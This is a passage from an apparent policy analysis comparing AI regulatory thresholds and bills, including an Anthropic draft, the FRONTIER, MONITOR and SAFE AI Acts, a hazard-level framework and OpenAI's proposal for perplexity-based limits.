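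Officials may also weaken a rule by taking months to determine a result, as the nuclear regulator has done with some inspection findings. If the response is fixed in advance, people will argue about what the result was instead of what to do about it. That is still progress, because they can check a log of 20 attempts to settle how often a model succeeded, but not to settle how worried an official ought to be.

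On balance, the case for rules is strongest for the early steps that take few resources: testing the model, telling likely targets and repeating the test. Taking one of these steps by mistake does little harm compared with delaying it. Severe restrictions are rarer and depend more on the circumstances, so a named official should probably keep the final decision and be required to give reasons for acting or declining to act.

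### Lines that oblige and lines that limit

A threshold can require the government to act once a measurement crosses it, or it can forbid the government to act before then. The bank rule requires regulators to act when a bank's capital is too low but lets them act sooner.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a risk threshold that mainly limits the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.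 Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them since June. The company has an interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it, but so does any other developer that might receive a similar letter.

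The draft provides for outside evaluators, which most of the reporting laws do not. Its threshold, "imminent risk", is less satisfactory because no test measures it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and a month's delay would cost $50 million. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the cost of the delay, but a court might well decide that a 10% chance is not imminent.

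### Bills in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is the broadest of the federal proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his executive order. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that large developers would have to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents. The draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and it would override state laws on model development for three years.

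CAISI's standards would be voluntary, however, so a model that fell short of them would not trigger a government response. The draft does define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. That definition could become a threshold if a later law attached a response to it.

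In July the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules. State penalties are also for breaking reporting rules, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

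Three of the newest bills would go further by letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, none of which would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who measures | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
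| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The developer needs the government's approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, also before internal use, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

The MONITOR Act makes delay the default, so a time limit on reviews matters more in this bill than in the other two.

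The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full set of triggers. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. CAISI would then have to set its thresholds for models much more capable than any it had tested when the law passed.

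Even with a legal power to stop a model, officials without a preset trigger would have to decide, under pressure, which reading justified using it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US House proposed a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. In *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, a House of Commons committee also proposes a power to stop dangerous AI. This would be a large change for Britain, which has no statute on frontier models.

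### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal that names no author, starts with the threshold for government action rather than the power to act. Agencies responsible for technical standards, defence, intelligence and health, together with the national laboratories, would sort AI models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each level. They would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. The scheme is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

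The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and check that the safeguards matched the hazard. They could therefore catch a model that moved up a level during training much earlier than a test just before release would.

The plan specifies who sets the threshold and who measures models against it, but not who could stop a model whose safeguards fell short, how long a restriction could last or how a company could appeal. A model may also move up a level when its developer trains it further or gives it better tools, whereas a laboratory can rely on its biosafety level for years because a germ's properties change slowly. The plan's six-month deadline is ambitious. Agencies already have a usable measure for cyberattacks, but they would have to invent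 one for loss of control.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed that developers themselves agree on limits. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits on AI development, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

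Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p1 is the probability that the model gave to the first word or piece of a word that actually came next, p2 the probability it gave to the second, and so on up to pn, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Unlike most capability tests, the measure is easy to calculate, and anyone with access to the model can check it. But companies would have to use the same unseen text and allow for differences in how their models divide words into tokens.

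*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. They did write that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the real danger than perplexity, since a model could stay within a perplexity limit after people could no longer follow its reasoning, but it is also harder to measure.

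Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to collaborate but objected that the measure misses what reinforcement learning adds, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss support the first objection, since perplexity depends directly on loss.

The objection is strong enough to rule out using perplexity alone to trigger a restriction, but perplexity could still serve as a screen, like training compute. If a company reported a sharp fall in perplexity, officials would learn that a more capable base model existed, perhaps months before its release, and could ask to test it.
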